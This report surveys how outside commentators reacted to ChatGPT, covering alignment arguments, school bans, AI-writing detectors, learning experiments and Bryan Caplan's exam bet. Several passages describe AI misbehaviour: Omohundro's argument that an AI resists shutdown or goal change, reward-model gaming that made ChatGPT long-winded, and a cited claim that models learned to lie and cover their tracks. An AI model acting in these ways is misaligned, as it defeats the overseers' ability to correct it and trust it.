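# Outside commentators and the first public alarm about AI after ChatGPT

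## The launch of ChatGPT, the commentators and the arguments that already existed

ChatGPT is a chat assistant, a consumer product in which a language model answers in conversation. A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train further to follow instructions. OpenAI, a San Francisco company that began as a nonprofit laboratory, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within months, people who had never thought much about artificial intelligence were arguing about cheating, unemployment and human extinction.

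Much of the public argument about AI after ChatGPT's launch came from teachers, economists, journalists, essayists and investors. Specialists had already spent years on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Some feared that AI posed an existential risk, meaning it might cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Many people first encountered these ideas in 2023, often through writers who had only recently learned of them themselves.

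### What OpenAI released

OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT as a free "research preview" that would help the company learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. That day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, described ChatGPT as an early demo with many limitations, in posts reprinted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025).

Most of the technology was already in use, though mainly among specialists. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, reached people chiefly through an API, which lets programmers connect their own software to the model. OpenAI also found it tricky to make GPT-3 produce exactly what a user wanted, as Kahn (2023) reported in *The inside story of ChatGPT* for *Fortune*.

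OpenAI's remedy was to train on human judgements. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained a model from its newer GPT-3.5 series to imitate them. Trainers then ranked alternative replies to the same message from best to worst. OpenAI used these rankings to build a reward model, a second program that estimates how highly a person would rate a reply. It then adjusted ChatGPT, by trial and error, towards replies that the reward model scored highly, and repeated the procedure several times. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI had already used it on InstructGPT, an earlier model that followed single instructions, and now applied it to dialogue.

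The launch post compared ChatGPT with InstructGPT using a trick request about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT described an excited visitor who enjoyed his stay. ChatGPT's reply began with the fact that Columbus died in 1506, and only then imagined the visit. OpenAI also acknowledged in the post that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but false answers, changed its answer when a user rephrased the question, guessed what users meant when requests were ambiguous, and occasionally complied with harmful requests. Critics would make several of the same complaints over the following year.

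Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, thought ChatGPT was "not a particularly interesting scientific advance", according to the news agency report in Inquirer's *ChatGPT* (2023). Altman's account supports LeCun on that narrow point, since OpenAI had already offered the underlying model to programmers for about ten months. The novelty was that people without technical skills could now use it.

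### How fast it spread

More than a million people tried ChatGPT within five days of its launch. The investment bank UBS estimated that it had 57 million users by the end of December 2022, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023), a note from the Washington think tank ITIF. For January 2023, UBS estimated 100 million monthly users. TikTok took about nine months after its global launch to reach that size and Instagram took two and a half years, according to *ChatGPT sets record for fastest growing user base* (2023), a Reuters story in Cyprus Mail.

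These early totals are a bank's estimates, not OpenAI's counts. The same note gave an average of 13 million visitors a day, about an eighth of the monthly total, so many of the first 100 million were probably only trying it out.

People kept coming back to ChatGPT. OpenAI announced 100 million *weekly* users on 6 November 2023, according to Gergely Orosz's newsletter *Inside OpenAI*. A weekly count is stricter than a monthly one, so this was real growth from the earlier figure of 100 million monthly users. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) calculates that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted the product by July 2025. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives a figure of 1.2 billion users in September 2026.

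The response to ChatGPT surprised Altman. On 12 January 2023, at an event in San Francisco for the venture capital newsletter StrictlyVC, he said he would have expected "one order of magnitude less of everything", or about a tenth of the attention and the users. In the transcript, StrictlyVC's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview* (2023), he explains that GPT-3 had been public for almost three years and the step from there to ChatGPT was small. He felt he should have been able to predict the response, and he wanted to work out why he was "sort of miscalibrated on that". He had been watching the technology, but the public was responding to access, which had changed much more.

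According to a press account quoted in Willison (2023), some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. The people who knew most about the system underestimated the number by a factor of ten or more, only a week ahead. That is a reason not to judge teachers and columnists too harshly for their mistakes on questions that took years to settle.

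### Who counts as an outsider

In this report, an outside commentator is someone with a public audience who did not work in AI safety research or advocacy in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. We can learn more about what ChatGPT changed from a newspaper columnist who had never written about AI before then than from someone who had been warning about it since 2014 and would probably have continued anyway.

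AI ethics critics, a separate group, study present harms such as bias, labour abuse and surveillance, and often reject talk of extinction. Their concerns made the news in January 2023, when *Time* reported on the Kenyan workers who labelled descriptions of torture and abuse so that ChatGPT could learn to avoid such material. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, according to Tech Monitor.

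It makes more sense to count Elon Musk with the insiders, although he technically fits the definition of an outside commentator because he was running Tesla, SpaceX and Twitter in November 2022. He attended the July 2015 dinner at which OpenAI's founders discussed starting a rival to Google, gave money to the new laboratory and sat on its board until 2018.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, is harder to classify. He never worked in AI safety, but he knew the field's arguments better than most journalists did. In 2008 he debated the subject at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research, mostly taking the sceptical side.

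Geoffrey Hinton was an expert on how the systems work, but he had only recently come to worry about what might go wrong. He had shared computing's Turing Award for his work on neural networks, the kind of program behind language models. When ChatGPT appeared, he was at Google, working on AI but not on its safety. In May 2023 he left the company so that he could speak freely about the dangers.

### Three arguments that were older than ChatGPT

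The oldest of the arguments the public was about to meet is that goals are hard to specify. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, made it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in the journal *Science* in May 1960. Wiener (1960) considered a machine that learns to play a war game. If the written rules for winning differ from what the country really wants, the machine may well find a policy that wins on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart", national survival included. Wiener also recalled the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carrying water and nearly drowns before his master returns. A contributor to LessWrong, an online forum where much early discussion of AI risk took place, reproduced both passages in *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical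 Consequences of Automation"* and was struck by how closely they matched the forum's themes.

A more capable machine makes this problem worse, because it searches more widely and finds more ways to satisfy the letter of an instruction. ChatGPT was a harmless example. OpenAI wanted helpful answers but could measure only how trainers ranked them. Trainers preferred longer answers that looked comprehensive, so the chatbot became long-winded.

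Altman offered a partial reply when he told the StrictlyVC audience that earlier research had set agents to compete with one another in games, whereas developers can tell a language model in ordinary words which values to follow. He admitted that this did not yet work perfectly. The two sides disagreed about whether a system that can describe what people want will also act on it, and in early 2023 neither had much evidence about systems more capable than ChatGPT.

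The second argument concerns correction. If developers give a machine the wrong goal, the natural remedy is to switch it off or change the goal. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that a sufficiently intelligent system will tend to resist both. His example was a chess robot. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) gives the reasoning in three steps: the robot's goal is to play good chess; it plays no chess if someone has turned it off; therefore it should try to keep itself from being turned off. The robot has a similar reason to protect the goal itself. If someone altered it to care about checkers too, it would play less chess, which is bad by its present standard. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a text on Omohundro's website, allows for rare exceptions, such as a system so poor that it accepts payment for modifying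 its goals.

Omohundro's argument doesn't require fear, malice or consciousness, and almost any goal could replace chess. Altman missed this when he assured his audience in January 2023 that "it's not like the AI wakes up and decides to be evil", since Omohundro's robot makes no such decision. The argument does require a system that pursues a stable goal and plans ahead. The ChatGPT of 2022 barely fitted that description, because it produced a reply and then waited for the next message. Critics could fairly object that the argument concerned a different kind of machine, and defenders could fairly reply that companies were trying to build one.

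The third argument is about AI's developers, whose competition leaves little time for safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a technical report by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, turned this argument into a small mathematical model. Each team in the model has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of *c* − *s* finishes first, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. For example, a team with a capability of 0.6 and a safety level of 0.9 scores −0.3, so it loses to a weaker team with a capability of 0.5 and a safety level of 0.5, which scores 0. The winner's AI then has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. The report found that the danger can grow with the number of teams, with their dislike of seeing a rival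 win and, more surprisingly, with how much they know about one another's progress.

OpenAI's own history fits the pattern. Its founders feared that Google, which had bought the London laboratory DeepMind, would reach human-level AI first and monopolise it, so they started another laboratory. After ChatGPT appeared, Google reportedly declared an internal "code red", and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $10 billion more in OpenAI. Investors gave generative AI start-ups more than $21 billion in the first nine months of 2023, compared with just over $5 billion in 2022, according to the Bloomberg review in Financial Advisor.

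Those sums show that there was a race, but not that anyone skimped on safety to stay in it. Altman argued that early release was the cautious choice, because institutions could get used to weak systems before strong ones arrived.

### The year in dates

- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **Early January 2023:** New York City's public schools restrict access to it.
- **12 January:** Altman admits that he misjudged the public's reaction.
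- **23 January:** Microsoft and OpenAI announce their enlarged partnership.
- **1 February:** OpenAI announces a paid version at $20 a month.
- **16 February:** *The New York Times* publishes a reporter's conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney.
- **14 March:** OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model.
- **22 March:** The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.
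- **1 May:** *The New York Times* reports that Hinton has left Google.
- **2 May:** Hollywood screenwriters go on strike, partly over AI.
- **16 May:** Altman testifies before a US Senate subcommittee.
- **30 May:** Industry leaders and researchers sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- **30 October:** President Joe Biden signs an executive order on AI.
- **1 November:** The British government opens the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
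- **6 November:** OpenAI announces 100 million weekly users.
- **17 November:** OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who returns within days after a staff revolt.

### Which predictions can earn a verdict

A prediction is checkable if it is a dated public statement specific enough for later evidence to confirm or refute. Only checkable predictions can usefully be called right or wrong, and each gets one of four verdicts.

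- **Held up:** the evidence to December 2026 agrees with the words as the commentator published them.
- **Failed:** the evidence contradicts them.
- **Mixed:** part of the statement came true, or the direction was right and the size or the date was wrong.
- **Cannot yet be judged:** the deadline has not arrived, or the evidence is too thin to settle the matter.

The guess of 100,000 users in OpenAI's betting pool could be checked because it had a number and a deadline, and it was wrong. At the StrictlyVC event, Altman also said that commercial fusion power could reach the electricity grid by about 2028 if regulators cooperated. That prediction cannot yet be judged.

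Vague warnings can't be tested. If a columnist had written in March 2023 that "AI will soon turn our schools upside down", the claim would have seemed right whether most schools banned chatbots or adopted them. If neither happened, the columnist could still say that "soon" had not run out. If the columnist had instead predicted that more than half of American secondary schools would stop setting essays as homework by June 2025, a survey could have shown whether the prediction was right or wrong.

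Real warnings were often vaguer. *Fortune*'s editor-in-chief opened her letter to readers that January with "The A.I. meteor is coming, and we are not prepared" (Shontell, 2023, *ChatGPT shows that the A.I. revolution has arrived. We're not ready*). The line conveys alarm well, but it gives no date and no measure of the effects. Altman's line from the same month, that the worst case was "lights-out for all of us", cannot be scored for a further reason. It describes a possibility without giving a probability, so humanity's survival to December 2026 does not count against it.

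## Teachers' predictions about essays, cheating and school bans

ChatGPT was released when end-of-term essays were due at American universities, and teachers were among the first outside commentators to publish predictions about its effects. One writer with teaching experience went further than Altman or *Fortune*'s editor by predicting when those effects would occur.

### Two essays in *The Atlantic*

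Six days after ChatGPT's launch, Stephen Marche, a novelist who had once taught Shakespeare at university, published *The College Essay Is Dead* (Marche, 2022). He asked readers to grade a competent but rather empty paragraph about learning styles, which Mike Sharples, a professor in Britain, had produced with GPT-3 to persuade educators to rethink how they assess students. Marche leaned towards a B+. He thought it read like filler, but that most student essays did too. He also quoted Kevin Bryan of the University of Toronto, who had decided within days of the launch that nobody could set take-home exams or homework any more.

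Marche expected academia to need ten years to face the new reality: two for students to work out the technology, three more for professors to notice that students were using it, and another five for administrators to decide "what, if anything, to do about it". Counting from December 2022, students had until the end of 2024, professors until the end of 2027 and administrators until the end of 2032. The figures are partly a joke about slow universities, and Marche claimed no basis for them beyond his own experience, but they are specific enough to check.

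Three days later, Daniel Herman, an English teacher at Maybeck High School in Berkeley, California, wrote in *Chatbot GPT and The End of High School English* (Herman, 2022) that the program "may signal the end of writing assignments altogether". He had tried it on several prompts and thought the results were better than most of what an average teacher reads.

Herman sorted American pupils into three groups. The weakest are still learning to write grammatically and legibly, the middle group is working on argument and organisation, and a fortunate few can work on tone and rhythm. He suggested that if a machine supplies the basics, perhaps every pupil can start in the top group. But then writing no longer works as a test. A good cover letter impresses an employer mainly because it shows that the applicant is competent and can express things clearly, which a letter written by a chatbot doesn't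 show. Other teachers were planning to have essays written by hand or in class. Herman called that shortsighted because he thought the real question was whether the work was still worth doing.

Herman hedged almost everything in his essay with "may" or "maybe", so little of it can be judged right or wrong. By the following September he had dropped the hedges. He wrote "Good-bye and good riddance" to teaching essays and moved his class from writing to reading. One of his pupils had spent weeks on a paper about whaling and global capitalism, then watched ChatGPT produce a similar one in seconds. Jacobs (2023) reports in *Let AI do it* that Herman now predicted future college students would not need to write research papers. Herman gave no date, so the prediction cannot yet be judged.

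### Mollick's alternative

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, saw the same threat to the essay but decided to teach with the tool anyway. He set out his plan in early 2023 in *All my classes suddenly became AI classes*, a post on his newsletter One Useful Thing. Students could use AI to write if they credited it and handed in their prompts. He would now expect only high-quality prose, since nobody had an excuse for anything less. He also raised the workload by requiring a working product demonstration within six weeks, which had once been rare.

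In one of his exercises, ChatGPT wrote an essay on a concept from the course, and the student had to improve it over several rounds by correcting errors and adding evidence. ChatGPT tends to oversimplify, so the student needed to understand the concept to improve the essay.

Mollick admitted that he was lucky to teach business, where prose is a means to an end. He expected composition classes, where students are there to learn to write, to "return to blue books and longhand essays" (blue books are the booklets in which American students write exams by hand). He described bans and detection software as stop-gaps, and WHYY's *'Everybody is cheating'* reported that he told NPR he probably couldn't have stopped his students from using AI. In the same story, another Wharton professor who had tried his MBA final exam on ChatGPT said he would have given it a B or B-minus. That same month, the economist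 Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get A's on five out of six of his own exams by early 2029.

### New York's block and its reversals

New York City, which runs the largest school system in the United States, initially blocked ChatGPT. Its spokeswoman, Jenna Lyle, said in an email reported by Government Technology that the block began in December 2022 at the request of schools. Officials confirmed it on 3 January 2023. Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks* reported that Lyle cited concerns about the safety and accuracy of the chatbot's content and argued that quick answers do not build "critical-thinking and problem-solving skills".

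Headlines overstated the block, which covered only the department's own devices and networks. Any pupil with a phone could get round it, and schools could ask for access. Adam Stevens, a history teacher at Brooklyn Tech, still thought it counterproductive. He told Chalkbeat that people had raised the same worries about Google, and that ChatGPT threatened schools only because they had taught children "to pursue rubric points and not knowledge".

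City & State's *After banning ChatGPT, NYC Schools consider how to use it* (2023) reported that by February officials were looking for suitable "guardrails". The reversal came on 18 May, when Banks, the system's chancellor, wrote in *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard* that "knee-jerk fear and risk" had overlooked what the technology could do for pupils and teachers. He encouraged its use mainly because pupils would work in a world where understanding generative AI was crucial, and because the gap between rich and poor would widen unless schools shared its benefits fairly. He had consulted technology companies and his own teachers, some of whom already had classes asking ChatGPT questions and checking its answers.

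Banks did not show that Lyle's worry about thinking skills was mistaken, and neither had evidence on the point because nobody had yet run the trials. Los Angeles and other large districts had also blocked the site (Education Week, 2023), so New York's reversal attracted wide attention. In October the city announced an AI Policy Lab (Klein, 2023), but it did not publish its first formal guidance until March 2026 (New York City Public Schools, 2026).

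The city reversed its policy again on 2 September 2026, when a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced a one-year moratorium on pupils' use of generative AI from nursery to eighth grade, when children are 13 or 14. It applies to nearly 600,000 pupils, two-thirds of the system, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). High schools may run small supervised pilots, and teachers may still use AI to plan lessons. The school system's reason, given in *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, is that these tools can help students "bypass thinking they need to do themselves", which is almost the same argument Lyle made in January 2023.

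Los Angeles suspended student AI use on its devices the same day. Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education non-profit Digital Promise, called New York's decision a "knee-jerk reaction" that would leave poor children behind, according to Klein's *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (2026). Banks had used the same adjective and made the same argument about fairness three years earlier. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reported that city officials have admitted they have little hard data on how much AI their schools use. The 2023 block probably should not be dismissed as an embarrassing panic.

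### How detectors work

A university that neither bans chatbots nor welcomes them needs to know who has used one. In early 2023 several companies offered software to detect chatbot use, including Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities already had.

Some detectors measure *perplexity*, which is how surprising a sequence of words is to a language model. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so their prose usually scores low. GPTZero, a popular commercial detector, also measures how much the surprise varies through the text. Other detectors are classifiers, programs trained on many labelled examples of human and machine writing. Either way, the program produces a score, and someone has to set the threshold above which a text counts as AI-written. Raising the threshold reduces false accusations but lets more machine text through, as Jabarian and Imas explain in *Artificial Writing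 and Automated Detection* (2025).

No cleverness in the software can remove this trade-off altogether. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, imagines a perfect detector that knows exactly how likely a human and an AI are to produce every possible text, in a pile where half the essays come from each. Its best policy is to name the likelier source. Even so, its average error cannot fall below

½ × (1 − TV),

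where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if humans and machines write identically and 1 if no text could ever come from both. With a TV of 0.8, the perfect detector still gets one essay in ten wrong. A longer text may give it more to go on, and paraphrasing gives it less.

### Why a small error rate accuses so many

OpenAI released its own detector on 31 January 2023. In a test on English texts, it recognised 26% of those written by AI and wrongly flagged 9% of those written by people. The company withdrew it on 20 July because of its low accuracy, according to a note added to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023).

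Suppose a college had run 1,000 essays through the detector, 100 of them written by AI. It would have flagged 26 of the AI essays and 81, or 9%, of the 900 honest ones. About three in four of the 107 students flagged would have done nothing wrong.

A much better detector has the same problem when cheating is rare. In Schnell's example, a detector catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 1% of 10,000 essays come from AI, it flags 95 AI essays and 495 human ones, so only about 16% of its flags are correct. If half the essays come from AI, 95% of its flags are correct. Teachers want the software to find out how many students cheat, but they need to know that roughly before they can interpret a flag.

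Turnitin put its AI detector's false-positive rate at 1%. At that rate, the 75,000 papers Vanderbilt University submitted in 2022 might have led to false accusations against about 750 students, according to its *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023). Washington State University estimated that nearly 1,500 assignments had probably been wrongly flagged in one term. A third of the AI cases that reached Washington State's hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's score was the only evidence, according to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026).

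The detectors also made more errors on essays by non-native English speakers. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of them as AI-generated. People writing in a second language often use a narrower vocabulary, which makes their prose more predictable and lowers its perplexity. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the rate fell to about 12%.

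Detectors have improved since then. In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research group, tested three commercial products on 495 passages published before ChatGPT existed. Two flagged none of the passages as AI-written, and the third flagged 4%. All three caught nearly every passage that a current model wrote from a simple prompt, but they missed 10% to 18% when the model imitated a particular author. Other products remain poor. Jabarian and Imas found that a free, open-source detector flagged 30% to 78% of human writing.

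Good detectors still cannot tell a student who polished an essay with AI from one who had AI write it. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, asked a model to improve the prose of published research abstracts, and two leading detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of the results. The researchers then ran the AI-written texts through a "humanizer", software that disguises machine prose, and the detectors caught fewer than 4% of them. Jabarian and Imas had found that one of the same detectors, Pangram, was robust to a different humanizer, so the result depends heavily on which one the student uses. Abstracts are not student essays, and the model's rewriting went beyond fixing grammar. Still, a student who discloses light editing may run a greater risk of being flagged than one who sets out to deceive.

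Vanderbilt's 2023 prediction that detection would "only become harder" as AI improved has proved partly right. Detectors now recognise unaltered AI text far more reliably than they did then, but they often miss text that has been disguised.

Newcastle and Westminster universities decided in 2026 to follow Southampton in not renewing their Turnitin contracts, though AI detection was not the only reason (Luckhurst, 2026, *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts*). In October 2026, a student at the University of Houston-Downtown overturned an F received after being accused of using AI (Wallace, 2026, *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*). Defenders of detectors argue for training and common rules instead of outright bans (*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, 2026), which is reasonable if instructors use the score only to start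 a conversation.

### Cheating, student use and the return of the blue book

Victor Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating in the Age of Generative AI*, compared high-school students' anonymous answers about cheating from before and after ChatGPT's launch. For years before the launch, 60 to 70% had admitted to at least one kind of cheating in the previous month. In 2023 the share stayed about the same or fell slightly. Turnitin's early figures also suggest that students' use of AI started slowly. In the first weeks after its detector appeared in April 2023, 3.5% of 38 million submissions contained at least 80% AI-written text, according to Campus Technology's *Turnitin* (2023).

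Those results come from the first few months, and use has grown a lot since. In a 2025 survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, 88% of undergraduates said they had used generative AI for assessed work, up from 53% a year earlier, and 18% had put AI-written text directly into it. Much of that use is legitimate, such as asking for an explanation of a concept. A RAND survey of people aged 12 to 29 found that about 71% used AI for school and 67% believed that this damages critical thinking, according to a summary of Chalkbeat's *How are NYC schools using AI?*. The share who believed this had been 54% earlier in the same year.

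Self-reports probably understate forbidden AI use, so a study of submitted essays is better evidence. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, examined 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. From 2023, applicants had to sign a statement that they had not used generative AI. GPTZero flagged virtually no essays from before ChatGPT, which suggests that it produced few false positives. In 2025 it flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants as mainly AI-written.

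The same study bears on Herman's idea that AI would take care of the basics. Essays improved after ChatGPT, mostly in grammar, style and clarity, with smaller gains in substance. But AI-written essays were associated with a chance of admission about 1.5 percentage points lower, after adjusting for the rest of the application. The programme did not screen for AI, but its readers could often recognise AI prose, and they marked down essays they suspected.

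Marche's timetable was partly right. Students were on schedule, since the share of AI-written applications rose by about 20 percentage points a year from 2023. Professors noticed within weeks, much sooner than he predicted, and administrators were making decisions by the summer of 2023, nine years before his deadline. He was closer to the truth if he meant lasting decisions, judging by universities' continuing arguments over detectors in late 2026. He declared the essay dead in his title, but the master's programme was still asking applicants for five essays in 2025. It did overhaul its admissions process after seeing the study's results.

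Mollick's forecast about blue books held up. In May 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that blue book sales had risen by more than 30% in a year at Texas A&M University and nearly 50% at the University of Florida, and by 80% over two years at the University of California, Berkeley. Handwritten, supervised work, which Herman thought shortsighted, has become a common response to ChatGPT, though campus bookshop sales are only a rough guide to how universities examine students, and take-home essays clearly survive.

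### Does the chatbot help students learn?

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment that tested Lyle's claim that quick answers do not build skills. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school took part in the autumn of 2023. In each of four maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, pupils practised problems on it, and then they took a closed-book test without help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some pupils had only their notes and textbook. Others could also use GPT Base, an ordinary chat window running GPT-4. The third group could use GPT Tutor, the same model with instructions to give hints and withhold the answer. For each problem, teachers had also given GPT Tutor the correct solution and a list of common mistakes.

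During practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the test, pupils who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, and pupils who had used GPT Tutor scored about the same as those without. Many of the GPT Base pupils had asked for the answer, which was wrong about half the time. They did not realise that they had learned less.

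Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, reported a different result from a physics course at Harvard. Each of 194 students studied one topic in class, solving problems in groups with instructors available to help, and another at home with a purpose-built AI tutor. Their median gain was more than twice as large with the tutor, and they usually spent less time.

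The safeguards explain part of the difference. The Harvard tutor, like GPT Tutor, had worked solutions in its instructions and led students through a problem one step at a time. But GPT Tutor only prevented the harm and did not raise test scores, so something else must account for Harvard's gains. The most likely explanation is that the AI replaced a different part of the learning process in each experiment. In Turkey, the teacher had already taught the topic, and pupils used the chatbot during practice, when they learn mostly through their own effort. At Harvard, the tutor delivered the lesson itself, at each student's pace, to students who were already good at studying. Both experiments tested students soon after the lesson, so neither measured what they remembered a term later.

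Lyle's worry therefore held up for an unrestricted chatbot, which is the kind most pupils have at home.

### Where teachers' worries met alignment arguments

Marche came closest to an alignment argument. He complained that engineers treat difficult questions about society and ethics as if the answers were obvious, and that this leads to catastrophe. Wiener had given a similar warning in 1960 about people who give a machine a goal without working out what they really want. But Marche's examples of catastrophe were social media and the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and he showed no concern that a machine might pursue goals of its own.

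Stevens described the problem of specifying goals without mentioning AI safety, using pupils rather than a machine as the example. Schools want pupils to gain knowledge but reward them for rubric points, so pupils produce work that earns rubric points. OpenAI had the same problem when its trainers preferred thorough answers and its chatbot became long-winded as a result.

The fear of dependence differs from the fear of losing control, but the two are connected because people can supervise a machine's work only if they can tell when it is wrong. The Turkish pupils who relied on GPT Base were learning less of the maths they would have needed to check it. None of the teachers made that connection in 2023. Safety researchers did work on the teachers' problem. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, and Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had joined the company to work on safety, helped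 create its failed detector.

The argument had reached a school announcement by September 2026, when Jo Anne Simon, a member of the New York State Assembly, supported the city's moratorium by citing a report from the evaluation group METR on OpenAI's models, which she said had learned "how to lie and cheat while covering their tracks". She was the only one of the fifteen people the mayor's office quoted that day to mention the report.

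## Bryan Caplan's bet that AI would fail his exams

While schools argued over how pupils would use ChatGPT, Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia, wanted to know how well it would do as a student. Caplan likes to settle arguments by betting. In his "Bettor's Oath", which the forecasting site Metaculus has reprinted, he promises that when someone challenges one of his claims, he will bet on it, refine it or take it back.

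Caplan's friends were giddy about ChatGPT, and his colleague Alex Tabarrok had assured him that AI could already beat most of their economics students. Caplan doubted it and expected ChatGPT to earn a C-, the grade he normally gives students who repeat a relevant slogan but show little understanding.

### A D in labour economics

In January 2023 Caplan gave ChatGPT the midterm exam he had set his labour economics students the previous autumn, and published every question, answer and mark in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*. Six questions, worth 10 marks each, required students to label a statement true or false (2 marks) and explain why (8 marks). Two longer questions were worth 20 marks each. Because Caplan grades on a curve, 60 out of 100 was enough for an A.

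ChatGPT scored 31. One statement on the exam was that if a government starts licensing car mechanics and the quality of their work doesn't improve, mechanics' wages will definitely rise. Caplan's answer was "true", because licensing keeps some people out of the trade while customers want as many repairs as before. ChatGPT answered "false" and got no marks. It also mixed up absolute and comparative advantage. In one question, an American worker could make 7 units of steel or 3 meals in an hour, and a Mexican worker could make 1 unit of steel or 2 meals. ChatGPT reasoned that Americans should specialise in steel because they make more of it. The right reason is that the American gives up less than half a meal to make a unit of steel, while the Mexican gives up two meals.

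Caplan concluded that ChatGPT did "a fine job of imitating a very weak GMU econ student". He conceded that he had not marked the exam blind and that a sceptic could call him biased.

Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, was surprised that anyone could be unimpressed by a D. Ten years earlier, a program could rarely write a coherent answer to an economics question, let alone a correct one. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett also quotes Scott Aaronson, who compared Caplan's reaction to calling a chess-playing horse unimpressive because it wins only three games in ten. Barnett, who was considering how fast such programs were improving rather than how good this one was, as Caplan did, offered a bet.

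### The terms

By 30 January 2029, Caplan must give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice. The AI gets one attempt at each, and Caplan grades the AI as if it were one of his students. If it earns an A or A- on at least five, Caplan owes Barnett $500. Otherwise Barnett owes Caplan $500. Caplan explained in *AI Bet!* that Barnett paid his $500 in advance, in January 2023, and that they adjusted the terms for expected inflation.

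Caplan sets and marks the exams, so Barnett can appeal if he thinks an exam was flawed or the marking unfair. The judge is Tabarrok or another economist whom both men accept, and can throw out the exam and replace it with Caplan's next most recent one. If the judge throws out more than four, the bet is off and Barnett gets his money back. If death or incapacity prevents either man from complying, Caplan's heirs keep the $500.

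### The 95 per cent argument

Caplan argued from a base rate, the share of past technologies that had disappointed. He wrote that new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver in at least 95% of cases. He didn't list the technologies or say how he had counted them. He allowed that AI might be an exception, but the enthusiasm looked to him more like "a mass hysteria".

If Caplan's chance of winning is *p*, an even $500 bet is worth, on average,

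500*p* − 500(1 − *p*) = 1,000*p* − 500 dollars

to him. At 95% that comes to $450, so by his own lights he had found a bargain. (The sum assumes that if he loses, he returns Barnett's stake and pays $500 of his own. The published terms don't spell this out, but otherwise Barnett could never come out ahead.)

The 95% is not really his chance of winning, though, because a technology can disappoint its admirers and still pass a midterm. Caplan gave a better guide later, when he said he had expected AI to get a C in 2023, a B three years later, and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. If each of the six exams is a coin toss between an A and a B, the chance of five or more A's is 7 in 64, or about 11%. That gives Caplan an 89% chance of winning and makes the bet worth about $390 to him. Both figures are probably a little high, since an AI that does well on one of his exams is likely to do well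 on the others.

### GPT-4 takes the exam

When GPT-4 came out that March, Collin Gray, a reader of Caplan's newsletter, gave it the same midterm, and Caplan graded it. GPT-4 got 73 out of 100, an A and what would have been the fourth-highest score in the class, Caplan reported in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. It still got only 3 out of 10 on the car mechanics question. Two of its perfect scores were on questions about what a named author had argued. Without those questions, it would have scored 53 out of 80, or 66%, still an A on Caplan's scale. Barnett had separately given GPT-4 the exam and scored it 66, imitating Caplan's "nitpicky" grading. He wasn't yet sure that it could win him the bet.

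Caplan first suspected that his January post, which included model answers, had got into GPT-4's training data. Friends who knew the field told him it hadn't. To make sure, he gave GPT-4 the midterm from an economic policy course that he was teaching for the first time and had no earlier exams for. Caplan (2023) reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class, and he compared himself to Doubting Thomas.

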